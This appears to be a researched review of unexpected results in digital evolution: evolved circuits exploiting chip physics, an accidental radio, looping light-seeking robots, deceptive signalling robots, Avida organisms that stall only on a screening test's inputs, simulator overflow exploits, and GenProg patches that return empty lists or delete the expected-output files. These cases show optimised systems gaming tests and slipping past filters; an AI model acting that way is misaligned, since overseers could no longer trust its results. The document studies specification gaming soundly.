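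Two gaits of Cheney's soft robots closely resembled those of animals. One robot crawled like an inchworm, using separate regions of muscle that contracted in turn, as the biceps and triceps do. Another ran with something like a horse's gallop. Stiff material supported its limbs as bone does, so they could be long and thin and still carry its weight. Cheney's team had supplied the stiff material and two kinds of muscle cell that already contracted in opposition, so evolution only had to arrange them. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution had to discover the benefit of opposing muscles from scratch, but that is true only of where the muscles went.

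Krčah noticed that some of his creatures had small body parts that seemed carefully placed but had no obvious function. One swimmer had what looked like an ornamental fin on its back. Its ancestry showed that the fin had begun as a large random block, added very early on, which later got in the way of swimming. Because Krčah's mutations could shrink or move a body part but never remove it, the block shrank over the generations to the smallest size allowed and moved to where it caused the least trouble, much like a vestigial organ in an animal. Sims's mutations could delete body parts, so the block might have disappeared completely in his system.

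## Circuits and robots evolved in hardware, 1996 to 2009

Some researchers avoided simulator exploits by using hardware evolution, in which a computer loads each candidate onto a real chip or robot and scores its behavior. But a candidate can still use any physical effect that influences the measurement, including effects the experimenter never considered, such as room temperature or radio noise from a nearby computer.

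### A tone discriminator without a clock

The best-known evolved circuit distinguishes between two tones. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by software. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, which had 64 by 64 cells. Each cell applies a simple logic function to signals from its neighbors and can also pass a neighbor's signal straight through. Eighteen bits set what each cell does, so the genome was 1,800 bits long. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

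The input was a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Thompson wanted the output to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not do the job.

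To score a circuit, the equipment played ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone, and added up the output voltage during each burst. If *S*₁ is the total for the 1 kHz bursts and *S*₁₀ the total for the 10 kHz bursts, then

fitness = |*k*₁*S*₁ − *k*₂*S*₁₀| / 10

Thompson chose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, which differ by less than 1 percent, so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so without this correction the copying circuits received a small score, and evolution could not get past them. An earlier score that checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1 had also failed. Thompson concluded that the score had to register very small improvements.

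The population started as 50 random circuits. Each new generation consisted of the best circuit from the previous one, unchanged, and 49 offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations per genome. Testing a circuit took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

An oscilloscope displayed the output voltage over time throughout. The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and by 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

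The waveforms looked absurd because the circuit was not really digital. Designers normally keep the transistors in a logic gate fully on or fully off. The experiment did not enforce that rule, so the evolved circuit could also use the voltages in between.

### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson first simplified the circuit on paper by removing every cell and wire that had no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then wrote a program to find out which cells the circuit used. It picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, tested the circuit again, and kept the cell frozen only if performance had not dropped. When no more cells could be frozen, 32 were left.

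Some of those 32 cells had no connecting path to the output. Freezing the ones in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. But freezing a cell further down made the circuit much worse, even though no other cell used the output Thompson had frozen. Two active connections passed through that cell, so its influence may have been very local.

The automatic test was unreliable for cells that had only a small effect. Freezing any one of them lowered the score by less than the measurement noise, so the program kept freezing them until the combined damage was obvious. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope himself for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

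His measurements showed that the unconnected cells affected the circuit, but not how. He named the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible routes. Lehman and colleagues later presented electromagnetic coupling as an established fact. The source of the circuit's timing is also uncertain. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that a later analysis found that the delays inside the circuit changed with the input frequency, "possibly" because of parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and components to store charge.

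### Temperature, location and robustness

The circuit had no clock, so its only time reference was the physical behavior of its components, which changes with temperature. The chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C during evolution, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. In each case, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, but these measurements suggest it was less fragile than that.

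Thompson had only indirect evidence in the 1997 paper that the circuit depended on one chip, because he did not try a second. He suspected that it would fail on another chip, since no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He tested this idea by loading the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit therefore depended somewhat on its location on the chip, and evolution could quickly adapt it to a new one. Lehman and colleagues' statement that it exploited the manufacturing peculiarities of one chip is plausible, but it goes beyond what Thompson tested.

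Thompson's proposed remedy was to vary the test conditions. He planned to use about ten chips from separate manufacturing batches, hold them at different temperatures, vary the supply voltage, and score each circuit on its performance across all of them. A circuit that relied on a quirk of one chip would then score badly on the others. The experimenter doesn't need to identify the quirk, which is a big advantage over patching faults one at a time. But the method only works for conditions that somebody thinks to vary, and Thompson said that success was not certain. Five years later, Bird and Layzell still reported that circuits evolved without design constraints did not always work under new conditions.

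### The oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator (a circuit that generates a regular wave) without capacitors. Engineers usually set the frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. Thompson's circuit suggested that evolution could find another way to set the frequency.

Layzell built a circuit board whose programmable switches could connect plug-in components in any combination. It had about 1,500 switches, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), and a computer could set them all in less than a millisecond. For this experiment he plugged in ten transistors.

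Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, evolution had nothing to start from, so he decided to reward any output at all, even noise. The score became:

- *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|), if *f* is above 60 Hz
- *a*, if *f* is 60 Hz or below

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *k* is a constant, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. A circuit earned points for producing an output and for keeping its frequency steady and close to the target. Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up an outside signal, and he set the 60 Hz limit to exclude the one he knew about, the hum of the mains supply, which is 50 Hz in Britain.

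Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with a frequency within 1 percent of the target and an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

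The score missed the instability because it was based on a very short sample. Twenty readings at intervals of 100 microseconds cover 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and *f*min / *f*max compares only readings from that period. A signal that held 25 kHz for those 2 milliseconds and had drifted to 20 kHz a tenth of a second later would have earned the maximum score for steadiness.

To receive radio, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial, and they were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed that the inputs were this sensitive by observing that, in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody's hand came near and fell again if that person was earthed. They are less certain where the signals came from, and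 they don't report switching off the PCs to check.

The radio is partly a case of a misspecified fitness function, since Layzell's score rewarded noise. But a programmer can look for the error behind a simulator exploit and remove it from the code, whereas Layzell's equipment was all working as it should. He could have shielded the board or tested each circuit for longer, but shielding would have kept out only radio, and other influences were reaching his circuits too.

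### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

In earlier experiments Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. The instrument was supposed to display the output without affecting it, but it also connected the circuit to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuits had evolved to use that path. He confirmed this in a circuit simulator, where the circuit worked if a resistor replaced the oscilloscope. Because the circuits worked while the oscilloscope was connected, checking their output with it could not reveal the problem.

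Other circuits oscillated well until somebody disconnected a soldering iron from the mains at a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, so only a tiny disturbance can have reached the board. The circuits did not need the iron, since they started again when Layzell reloaded them, whether it was on or off. But they did not oscillate if the switches were set in a different order during loading. Bird and Layzell think that the circuits depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, which only the original order produced. If so, disconnecting the iron probably just destroyed that condition.

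Even the successful oscillators were never fully explained. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. Layzell's simulation included all the parasitic capacitance he expected in the real circuit, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly played a part, but he could probe only their connections, not their internal circuitry.

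Bird and Layzell argue that evolution in a simulator could not have produced the radio, because a simulated circuit can respond only to what the programmer has included, and nobody simulating an oscillator would think to include the PC on the next desk. They call the radio only the second device to have built its own sensor. The first, which the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, was a dish of iron sulfate solution in which iron threads grew between electrodes. Pask supplied more current when the threads behaved as he wanted, and in about half a day the system could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

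They are right about physical signals such as radio waves, but simulated evolution can also exploit things the programmer didn't intend. Sims's creatures found a source of free energy in his simulator's arithmetic that he never meant to provide. A simulator's unintended effects all come from its own code, which someone can in principle read, whereas there is no such listing for a laboratory.

### Light-seeking robots that drove in loops

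Physical details can also favor a solution that actually performs the task. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) evolved controllers on eight small robots in a 1.3 by 2 metre pen with a lamp in the middle. No central computer ran the algorithm. Each robot stored an energy level that rose whenever it reached the lamp. Robots with more energy broadcast randomly chosen genes by infrared more often and were less likely to accept genes from their neighbors.

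A controller received a single bit indicating which light sensor, left or right, was brighter. Four numbers, each from −8 to 7, converted that bit into speeds for the two wheels, so there were 65,536 possible controllers. In the textbook solution, based on Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, the robot turns towards the brighter side and so weaves its way to the lamp. Watson and colleagues tuned a controller of this kind by hand for comparison.

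In many runs the robots instead evolved to drive in loops. A looping robot always turns the same way and responds to the light only by tightening or widening its curve. Some robots approached the lamp entirely in reverse. Over six runs of 140 minutes, the evolved robots reached the lamp more often than the hand-tuned ones. The statistical test gave a 0.935 probability that the advantage was real, slightly below the usual standard of 0.95.

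Lehman and colleagues, who include Watson, explain that spinning occupies an extremely large part of the search space, while the textbook solution occupies a tiny part. They add that spinning was more robust to differences between robots and that spinning robots got stuck in corners less often. In 2002 Watson and colleagues had proposed most of this only as hypotheses and warned that the real cause might be "more mundane". Lehman and colleagues say that the size of the search space came from later analysis, but give no figures.

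The controller is simple enough that part of that claim is easy to check. If the wheels follow the four numbers exactly, about 70 percent of the 65,536 controllers turn the same way whichever side is brighter, and about 10 percent always turn towards the brighter side. These figures support the explanation, though less strongly than "extremely large" and "tiny" suggest. They also don't measure how many of these controllers reach the lamp, and many of those that always turn the same way would just circle on the spot.

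The explanation based on speed has better evidence. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a hand-tuned robot that drove too fast had often gone too far by the time it detected that the light was on its other side. Watson and colleagues had to run it below top speed, and they saw looping robots drive faster. In a simulation with ideal sensors, the textbook solution might well have performed better.

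For the same reason, a controller evolved in a simulation that leaves something out can fail on the real robot. Watson and colleagues describe a remedy by the roboticist Nick Jakobi, who added random noise to every part of a simulation that was irrelevant or that he could not model accurately, so that no controller could evolve to depend on those parts. This resembles Thompson's plan for ten chips. Jakobi's method requires the experimenter to know in advance which features the robot needs, and Watson and colleagues doubted that anyone could keep doing this as environments became more complex.

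### Robots that misled their competitors

Robots can also exploit other robots. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved groups of two-wheeled robots that earned points for finding food and avoiding poison. The food and poison were both large red lights that the robots could tell apart only at close range. Each robot also had a blue light that the others could see. Lehman and colleagues report that, under conditions that favor altruism, the robots evolved to communicate where the food was, for example by lighting up once they reached it.

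When robots compete, one that signals others to the food puts itself at a disadvantage. In some cases, when robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to light up at the poison. This lured other robots away from the food, so the robots that did it left more descendants. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behavior, also reports that deceptive strategies emerged in related experiments by Dario Floreano and colleagues.

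Some robots reportedly kept lighting up at the food but drove behind it, where the others could not see the light. Mitri's group had expected competing robots to stop signaling. Lehman and colleagues mark the hiding behavior as a personal communication, so it rests on someone's recollection rather than a published measurement. They say the work used both real and simulated robots but do not specify which ones hid. If the account is accurate, a log of when each blue light was on would have shown these robots signaling at the food as usual, and only their positions would have revealed that they were hiding.

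## Digital organisms in biology experiments, 2001 to 2018

Biologists who experiment with digital evolution need tight control over conditions such as the mutation rate. Many of their surprises came from Avida, a system that Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown designed in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology. According to O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003), Adami had come across Tierra and wanted a similar system that he could experiment on, much as the microbiologist Richard Lenski did with bacteria. In the early years the team would leave Avida running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning, because a bug had changed the course of evolution. Adami said that for five years the hard part was getting to know the system perfectly.

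### Processor time for logic

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues describe the Avida system in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). Each organism is a loop of instructions, drawn from a set of 26, and has its own simulated processor. By default, it can't run its neighbors' code, which rules out parasites like Tierra's. In the 2003 experiments, 3,600 organisms lived on a grid, and each newborn replaced either its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbors. The hand-written ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the genome and 35 did nothing. Its offspring carried an average of 0.225 new mutations each.

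Organisms in Avida read 32-digit binary numbers and get extra processor time if they output the correct answer for one of nine logic functions. Only one instruction, nand, does any logic by itself. It compares two binary digits and gives 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Organisms have to build the other functions by combining nands.

The reward doubles with each nand a function requires, from a twofold speed-up for the simplest functions to a 32-fold speed-up for the hardest. An organism can earn each reward only once in its lifetime, and the rewards for different functions multiply. An organism that performed all nine functions would get 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as an equally long organism that performed none. The experimenter decides which computations earn processor time, although no fitness function ranks the organisms.

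### A test that removed only fast copiers

Ofria, who had moved to Michigan State University, wanted to study organisms with a high mutation rate. Such organisms can do well by performing tasks, which speeds up their copying, or by being robust, so that mutations harm their offspring less. Robustness can matter more than speed. Suppose type A makes three copies in the time type B makes two, but mutations ruin 60 percent of A's copies and only 20 percent of B's. A then leaves 1.2 working copies to B's 1.6.

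Claus Wilke, Ofria and others demonstrated this effect in Avida in 2001, and Caltech announced it as "survival of the flattest". The name comes from a picture in which height stands for copying speed and neighboring points stand for similar genomes. A is on a tall, narrow peak, while B is on a low, broad hill, where a small change to its genome slows its copying only slightly.

To study robustness separately, Ofria tried to stop copying speed from improving. Lehman and colleagues give the fullest account of what happened. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. Avida deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population. Ofria expected copying rates to stop improving. They stayed flat at first, then started to rise.

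He eventually traced the cause to the input numbers, which were the same in every test but varied in the main environment. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's numbers but to copy faster than their parents on other numbers. The test measured them as not copying at all, so Avida let them stay.

Ofria's filter selected for code that happened to stall on the test's inputs, so organisms could "play dead", as he put it, without detecting a threat or aiming to survive it. For example, two mutants might both be faster than their parent in the main environment. Avida would delete the one that was faster on all inputs. The other, whose code stalled on the test's particular numbers, would survive and leave descendants.

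The filter may also have preserved the defect. If Avida measured the parents in the same test, a parent that stalled there had a copying rate of zero. An offspring that had lost the defect would copy itself in the test and count as faster than its parent, so the filter would remove it.

Ofria next drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment's inputs. This helped, since the organisms no longer had fixed numbers to respond to, but copying rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarding tasks only some of the time. The random inputs were probably enough to produce this behavior. For example, a program that performs a task only if the number it reads is odd will perform it about half the time.

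### Why performing a task half the time can pay

A simple calculation explains how such organisms could spread. Suppose a mutation lets a program perform a task that doubles its copying speed, but the program performs it in only half of its lifetimes. It passes one test with probability 0.5. If it passes, its lineage grows 1.5-fold per generation relative to its ancestor's, the average of 1 and 2. Its expected number of descendants, again relative to the ancestor, is:

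- after one generation, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75
- after two generations, 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125
- after ten generations, 0.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 29

On average, the mutation is therefore a disadvantage over one generation but an advantage from the second generation on. More generally, a program that performs the task with probability *p* has an expected advantage of (1 − *p*)(1 + *p*)ⁿ after *n* generations. When *p* is 1, this is zero because Avida always deletes the program. The best value of *p* is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is one third over two generations and about 82 percent over ten.

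The calculation assumes that the mutation has no other effect and that the program's descendants never face the test again, but in reality they would face it whenever they mutated. If every copy had to pass a test against its parent, a quarter would fail because they would perform the task when the parent didn't. The lineage would still grow by an eighth per generation. This growth rate is also only an average. Half of these mutants leave no descendants, but a few that pass are enough in a population that keeps producing new ones.

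Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues don't explain why this worked where the tests had failed. It probably worked because Ofria was now measuring the same rate that gave an organism its advantage, so a program could no longer be slow when measured and fast the rest of the time. One lucky result also no longer protected an organism's descendants.

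### How well documented the episode is

The story rests on Ofria's recollections. Lehman and colleagues connect it with research that Wilke and others published in 2001, but the published summary of that work mentions neither a test environment nor organisms that stopped copying. It describes 40 pairs of populations that differed only in their mutation rate. In 12 pairs, the population with the lower rate had produced a dominant type that copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the dominant type in the other population. When the researchers made the two types compete at increasing mutation rates, the slower-copying type eventually won in all 12 cases.

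The episode may also be later than 2001. In October 2003 O'Neill quoted Lenski on an experiment that tested every new mutation before it entered the population and allowed or blocked it depending on its effect. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) later reported similar work, though it focused on harmful mutations rather than beneficial ones. An early account of Ofria's experience in the magazine *Discover* (2005) says that it happened "not long ago".

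The two accounts of the episode also differ. In Discover, the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, while in Lehman and colleagues' version they stopped copying. Either behavior would have got them past the filter, because an organism that processes no numbers earns no rewards and so copies slowly. Discover's account ends there. The randomized inputs, the part-time tasks and the final fix appear only in Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection, published at least 13 years after the events. Neither account includes measurements.

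The main outline of Ofria's story is still believable, because he told it within a few years and it is unflattering to him. He told Discover that he praised Avida as a system in which he could control anything, "except I can't get them to stop adapting". The biologist Francisco Ayala, whom O'Neill quotes, doubted that such systems could teach biologists much, since "Computers can give you only what you put in". Ofria had put in the fixed numbers, but he didn't learn that they mattered until he saw the behavior that evolved.

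### The EQU function

In the best-known Avida experiment, Lenski and colleagues traced how a complex ability can evolve in steps, a problem Darwin had discussed for the eye. They chose EQU ("equals"), the hardest of the nine rewarded functions. It compares two binary numbers digit by digit and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Drawing 19 instructions at random from a set of 26 would produce that exact program about once in 8 × 10²⁶ attempts.

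EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations over about 16,000 generations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, even though these populations produced nearly twice as many genotypes on average. None of the simpler functions was essential on its own. When the researchers removed the rewards for one or two of them at a time, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair answer if the question is whether complex features can evolve this way, but the experiment can't show how often natural environments reward the intermediate steps.

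To find out which instructions EQU needed, the researchers replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checked whether the organism could still perform the function. The count ranged from 17 to 43 among the 23 populations, with a median of 28. The lowest count is two fewer than the human program's, but it is a minimum estimate because that genome was partly redundant. Where two pieces of code can do the same job, disabling either one alone makes no difference, so the method counts neither. Thompson's program for freezing the cells of his circuit had a related weakness, because it also tested parts one at a time.

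Lenski and colleagues were surprised by how many harmful mutations lay on the way to EQU. Avida had recorded every ancestor, so they could examine each step. In the population they studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, each consisting of one to three mutations:

| Effect on fitness | Steps |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | 45 |
| Neutral | 48 |
| Harmful | 18 |

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these came immediately before EQU appeared. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, a simple function it had been using to gain processor time. Only two organisms ever had this damaged genome, and a mutation in one of their offspring produced EQU.

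The harmful mutation might have been unrelated to EQU, so the researchers reversed it in the first organism that could perform EQU. The organism lost the ability, which showed that the mutation was necessary in that genome. When they ran the same test on all 23 populations, they found five in which the last step before EQU was harmful, and in three of those EQU depended on it. Lehman and colleagues write that two mutations that halved fitness prepared the way for EQU, but Lenski and colleagues established this for only one of them. The mutation immediately after the other one cancelled its harmful effect.

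A later version of the experiment surprised Ofria more. The original gave organisms an unlimited supply of numbers. According to Discover, he ran it again with a limited supply, divided so that each portion served only one kind of operation. If many organisms performed the same operation, each got a smaller reward. This time EQU evolved in every trial, and in a fifth of the time. "It just floored me," said Ofria, who checked the result repeatedly. He suspected that evolution had more starting points because several types of organism now coexisted.

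### Genomes that doubled in length

Dusan Misevic, Ofria and Lenski submitted a paper on sexual reproduction in Avida, and the reviewers noticed that some of the data fell into two groups when they expected one. Lehman and colleagues report that the groups differed mainly in genome length. One had genomes close to the ancestor's 50 instructions, and the other had genomes about twice as long. Misevic's team knew that duplications were possible in theory, but not why the length should jump so sharply.

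An Avida organism normally copies one instruction, checks whether that was the last instruction of its genome, and repeats the loop if it wasn't. In some organisms a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so the check came only after every two copies. This made no difference to the length of the offspring if the genome had an even number of instructions. With an odd number, such as 51, the loop missed the end:

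1. The organism checks after copying 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 instructions, and hasn't finished.
2. In the next pass it copies instruction 51, the last one, and then immediately copies instruction 1 again, because the genome is circular.
3. The check finds that the most recent copy was not of the last instruction, so copying continues.
4. The organism goes through the whole genome a second time. The 102nd copy is of the last instruction again, and this time a check follows it.

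The offspring has 102 instructions, two complete genomes in a row. Twice an odd number is even, so its own offspring end at the right place and the length doesn't double again. That would explain why the second group was about twice as long as the ancestor, rather than four or eight times as long.

The longer genome was probably not much of a burden. In the EQU experiments, processor time was proportional to genome length, and if the same rule applied here, a doubled genome received twice the time for twice the copying. Checking half as often also saves instructions, as Tierra's unrolled loop did. Plants and animals sometimes duplicate their whole genomes too. Nobody had designed a mechanism for this in Avida, and it arose from the position of a single check in the hand-written copy loop.

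### Mutation rates that evolved towards zero

In Ofria's screening experiment, adaptation continued when he wanted it to stop. Jeff Clune, Misevic, Ofria and others had the opposite problem in a 2008 study that let the mutation rate itself evolve. Lehman and colleagues report that evolution turned mutation off entirely, which prevented any further adaptation. Researchers had commonly believed that evolution would find a better rate than a person could choose.

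A lineage benefits immediately from mutating less, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. If mutations ruin one offspring in ten, a lineage that stops mutating has 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as many working offspring per generation as its rivals, and after ten generations it is almost three times as numerous. The rivals could catch up if one of them produced a sufficiently useful mutation, but such mutations are rare, and few lineages that can still adapt may be left by the time one appears.

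The title of the 2008 paper limits the finding to "rugged fitness landscapes", in which a population often has to pass through worse genomes to reach better ones. The path to EQU, for example, included a mutation that halved fitness, and a lineage with a very low mutation rate would be unlikely to follow such a path. Lehman and colleagues add that mutation doesn't stop when the algorithm no longer selects for short-term gains in fitness.

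### Two results that students almost dismissed

Aevol, a French system that Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon developed, represents a genome more like DNA, as a long sequence in which non-coding stretches separate the genes. Knibbe built it during her doctorate to study how genes become arranged along a genome. None of her early results on gene order held up statistically, and the project seemed likely to fail.

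The one clear pattern in her data, which she thought trivial, was that populations with higher mutation rates evolved smaller genomes. She mentioned it to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret when they met in a corridor. He was struck that the non-coding part had shrunk as well as the genes.

The pattern matches Drake's rule, which says that genome size in real microbes is roughly proportional to the inverse of the mutation rate. A microbe with ten times the mutation rate per DNA letter tends to have a tenth of the genome. Theory already explained this for the genes. If each letter is miscopied with probability *u*, and *L* letters matter, the chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)ᴸ, or about *e*^(−*uL*). With one error per million letters, a million important letters are all copied correctly 37 percent of the time, but five million are all copied correctly less than 1 percent of the time. Beyond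 some length, selection can no longer keep the genes working.

That argument doesn't apply to non-coding sequence, where a wrong letter does no harm, and no model had predicted that it would shrink too. It shrank in Aevol because the system also included large rearrangements, which can delete or duplicate long stretches of the genome. A rearrangement that starts in non-coding sequence can still destroy the genes next to it, and more non-coding sequence presumably provides more places for rearrangements to start. A later mathematical model supported the general idea, finding that selection for robustness to large duplications and deletions strongly limits genome size.

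The second result came from research on cooperation by Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, and his colleagues. They let Aevol organisms secrete a molecule that helped all their neighbors but reduced the producer's own fitness. The researchers kept this penalty small until secretion evolved, and then increased it. Most populations soon lost their secretion genes. A few kept them, and did so again when the researchers reran the second stage many times from the same starting populations. The cause was therefore probably something in their genomes rather than chance.

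Frénoy read the genomes by hand. In the populations that kept secreting, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, sharing the same letters. Real DNA allows this because cells read genes three letters at a time. The sequence GATTACA gives GAT, TAC when read from the first letter and ATT, ACA when read from the second, so changing the third letter alters both GAT and ATT. Genes can also overlap on opposite strands. In Aevol, most mutations that would have switched off an overlapping secretion gene would also have damaged metabolism, which would have harmed the organism more than secretion did.

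Frénoy had never heard of overlapping genes and assumed they were an uninteresting quirk of Aevol. When he presented the results at a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that such genes exist in nature and that biologists do not fully understand how selection acts on them. There was some anecdotal evidence that microbes have similar protection against cheating, but nobody had studied gene overlap as an explanation for cooperation. Frénoy and his colleagues published the result in 2013.

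## Evolved programs and designs that met the score but not the purpose, 1996 to 2018

Biologists could publish an unexpected behavior, such as the overlapping genes in Aevol, as a finding, but engineers who evolve software or lenses want something they can use. If a candidate scores well without doing the job, they usually correct the scoring and start again, and the failure is known only through anecdotes. In one case, though, other researchers checked each of an evolutionary system's published successes and found far more failures than the anecdotes about that system suggested.

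### The aircraft brake

In 1997 Robert Feldt of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden was using genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, to produce control software that stops a landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls how hard the drums brake. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes a simulation in which the program set a new brake pressure every 10 metres. The aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, with at most 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable and 2.8 g on the pilot. The score was a sum of penalties, so a perfect program scored zero.

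Feldt expected evolution to need many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, it almost immediately produced nearly perfect programs, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

The published accounts disagree about what was wrong with the simulator. Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, say that the programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, which rolled over to zero. Suppose a simulator stores force in whole newtons, using 32 binary digits. The largest number it can hold is 4,294,967,295. Adding one more newton requires a 33rd digit, which the computer drops, leaving 32 zeros. A force about 12,000 times the cable's limit then registers as zero. A slightly larger force of 4,295,000,000 newtons would register as 32,704, still less than a tenth of the limit.

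Feldt (2002) gives a different explanation in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*. The programs returned "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer uses for the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. A test of whether NaN is greater than a limit is always false. If the simulator tested its limits in that way, a NaN force would not have broken any of them. An aircraft with a NaN speed would also have appeared to have stopped, because its speed would not have tested as greater than zero.

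The NaN account seems more likely. Zero force would put no stress on the cable or the pilot, but the aircraft would run past 335 metres, which carried a heavy penalty. Feldt's simulator was also written in Java, and his programs used decimal numbers, which in Java overflow to "infinity" rather than rolling over to zero. Infinity minus infinity is NaN, so the two accounts may describe the same exploit, with an overflow producing the NaN.

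The exploit worked so well that the whole population soon used it. Feldt found the fault easily once he traced one simulated landing, and he corrected it, checked the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. He was trying to evolve many different programs for the same task, so that a majority could outvote any program that failed. An error in the simulator would undermine that plan, because every program would evolve to fit it. Feldt (1998) therefore warned in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* that the evaluation software was a single point of failure.

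Feldt thought that other researchers had similar experiences but seldom wrote about them. He quoted the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who said that such bugs "are never reported in any publication".

### A tic-tac-toe move that crashed the other players

Also in 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network, and Lehman and colleagues report that it won many games by immediately playing a move very far away. The other programs enlarged their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the game.

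The network could output such distant squares because its output units were exponential. An input of 3 produces an output of about 20, and an input of 10 produces about 22,026. A board 22,026 squares wide and equally tall has about 485 million squares. At one byte per square, storing it would take far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

The fault was in the opponents' programs, which would have been safe if they had stored a list of moves instead of the whole board. The network won under the tournament's rules, so whether it cheated depends on whether the purpose was to win or to play well.

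### Three loopholes in GenProg's tests

The GenProg system evolves repairs for faulty C programs. The user supplies the program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg creates patches by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. A patch's fitness is the number of tests the patched program passes.

Lehman and colleagues, who include GenProg's developers Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, describe three ways GenProg passed tests without repairing anything. In the first, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, presumably because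 no human programmer would fix a sorting program by discarding the data.

Another experiment evolved repairs for broken programs and scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had saved in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers read them and saw that they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and with the files missing, every program got a perfect score. Selection could then no longer favor good repairs over bad ones.

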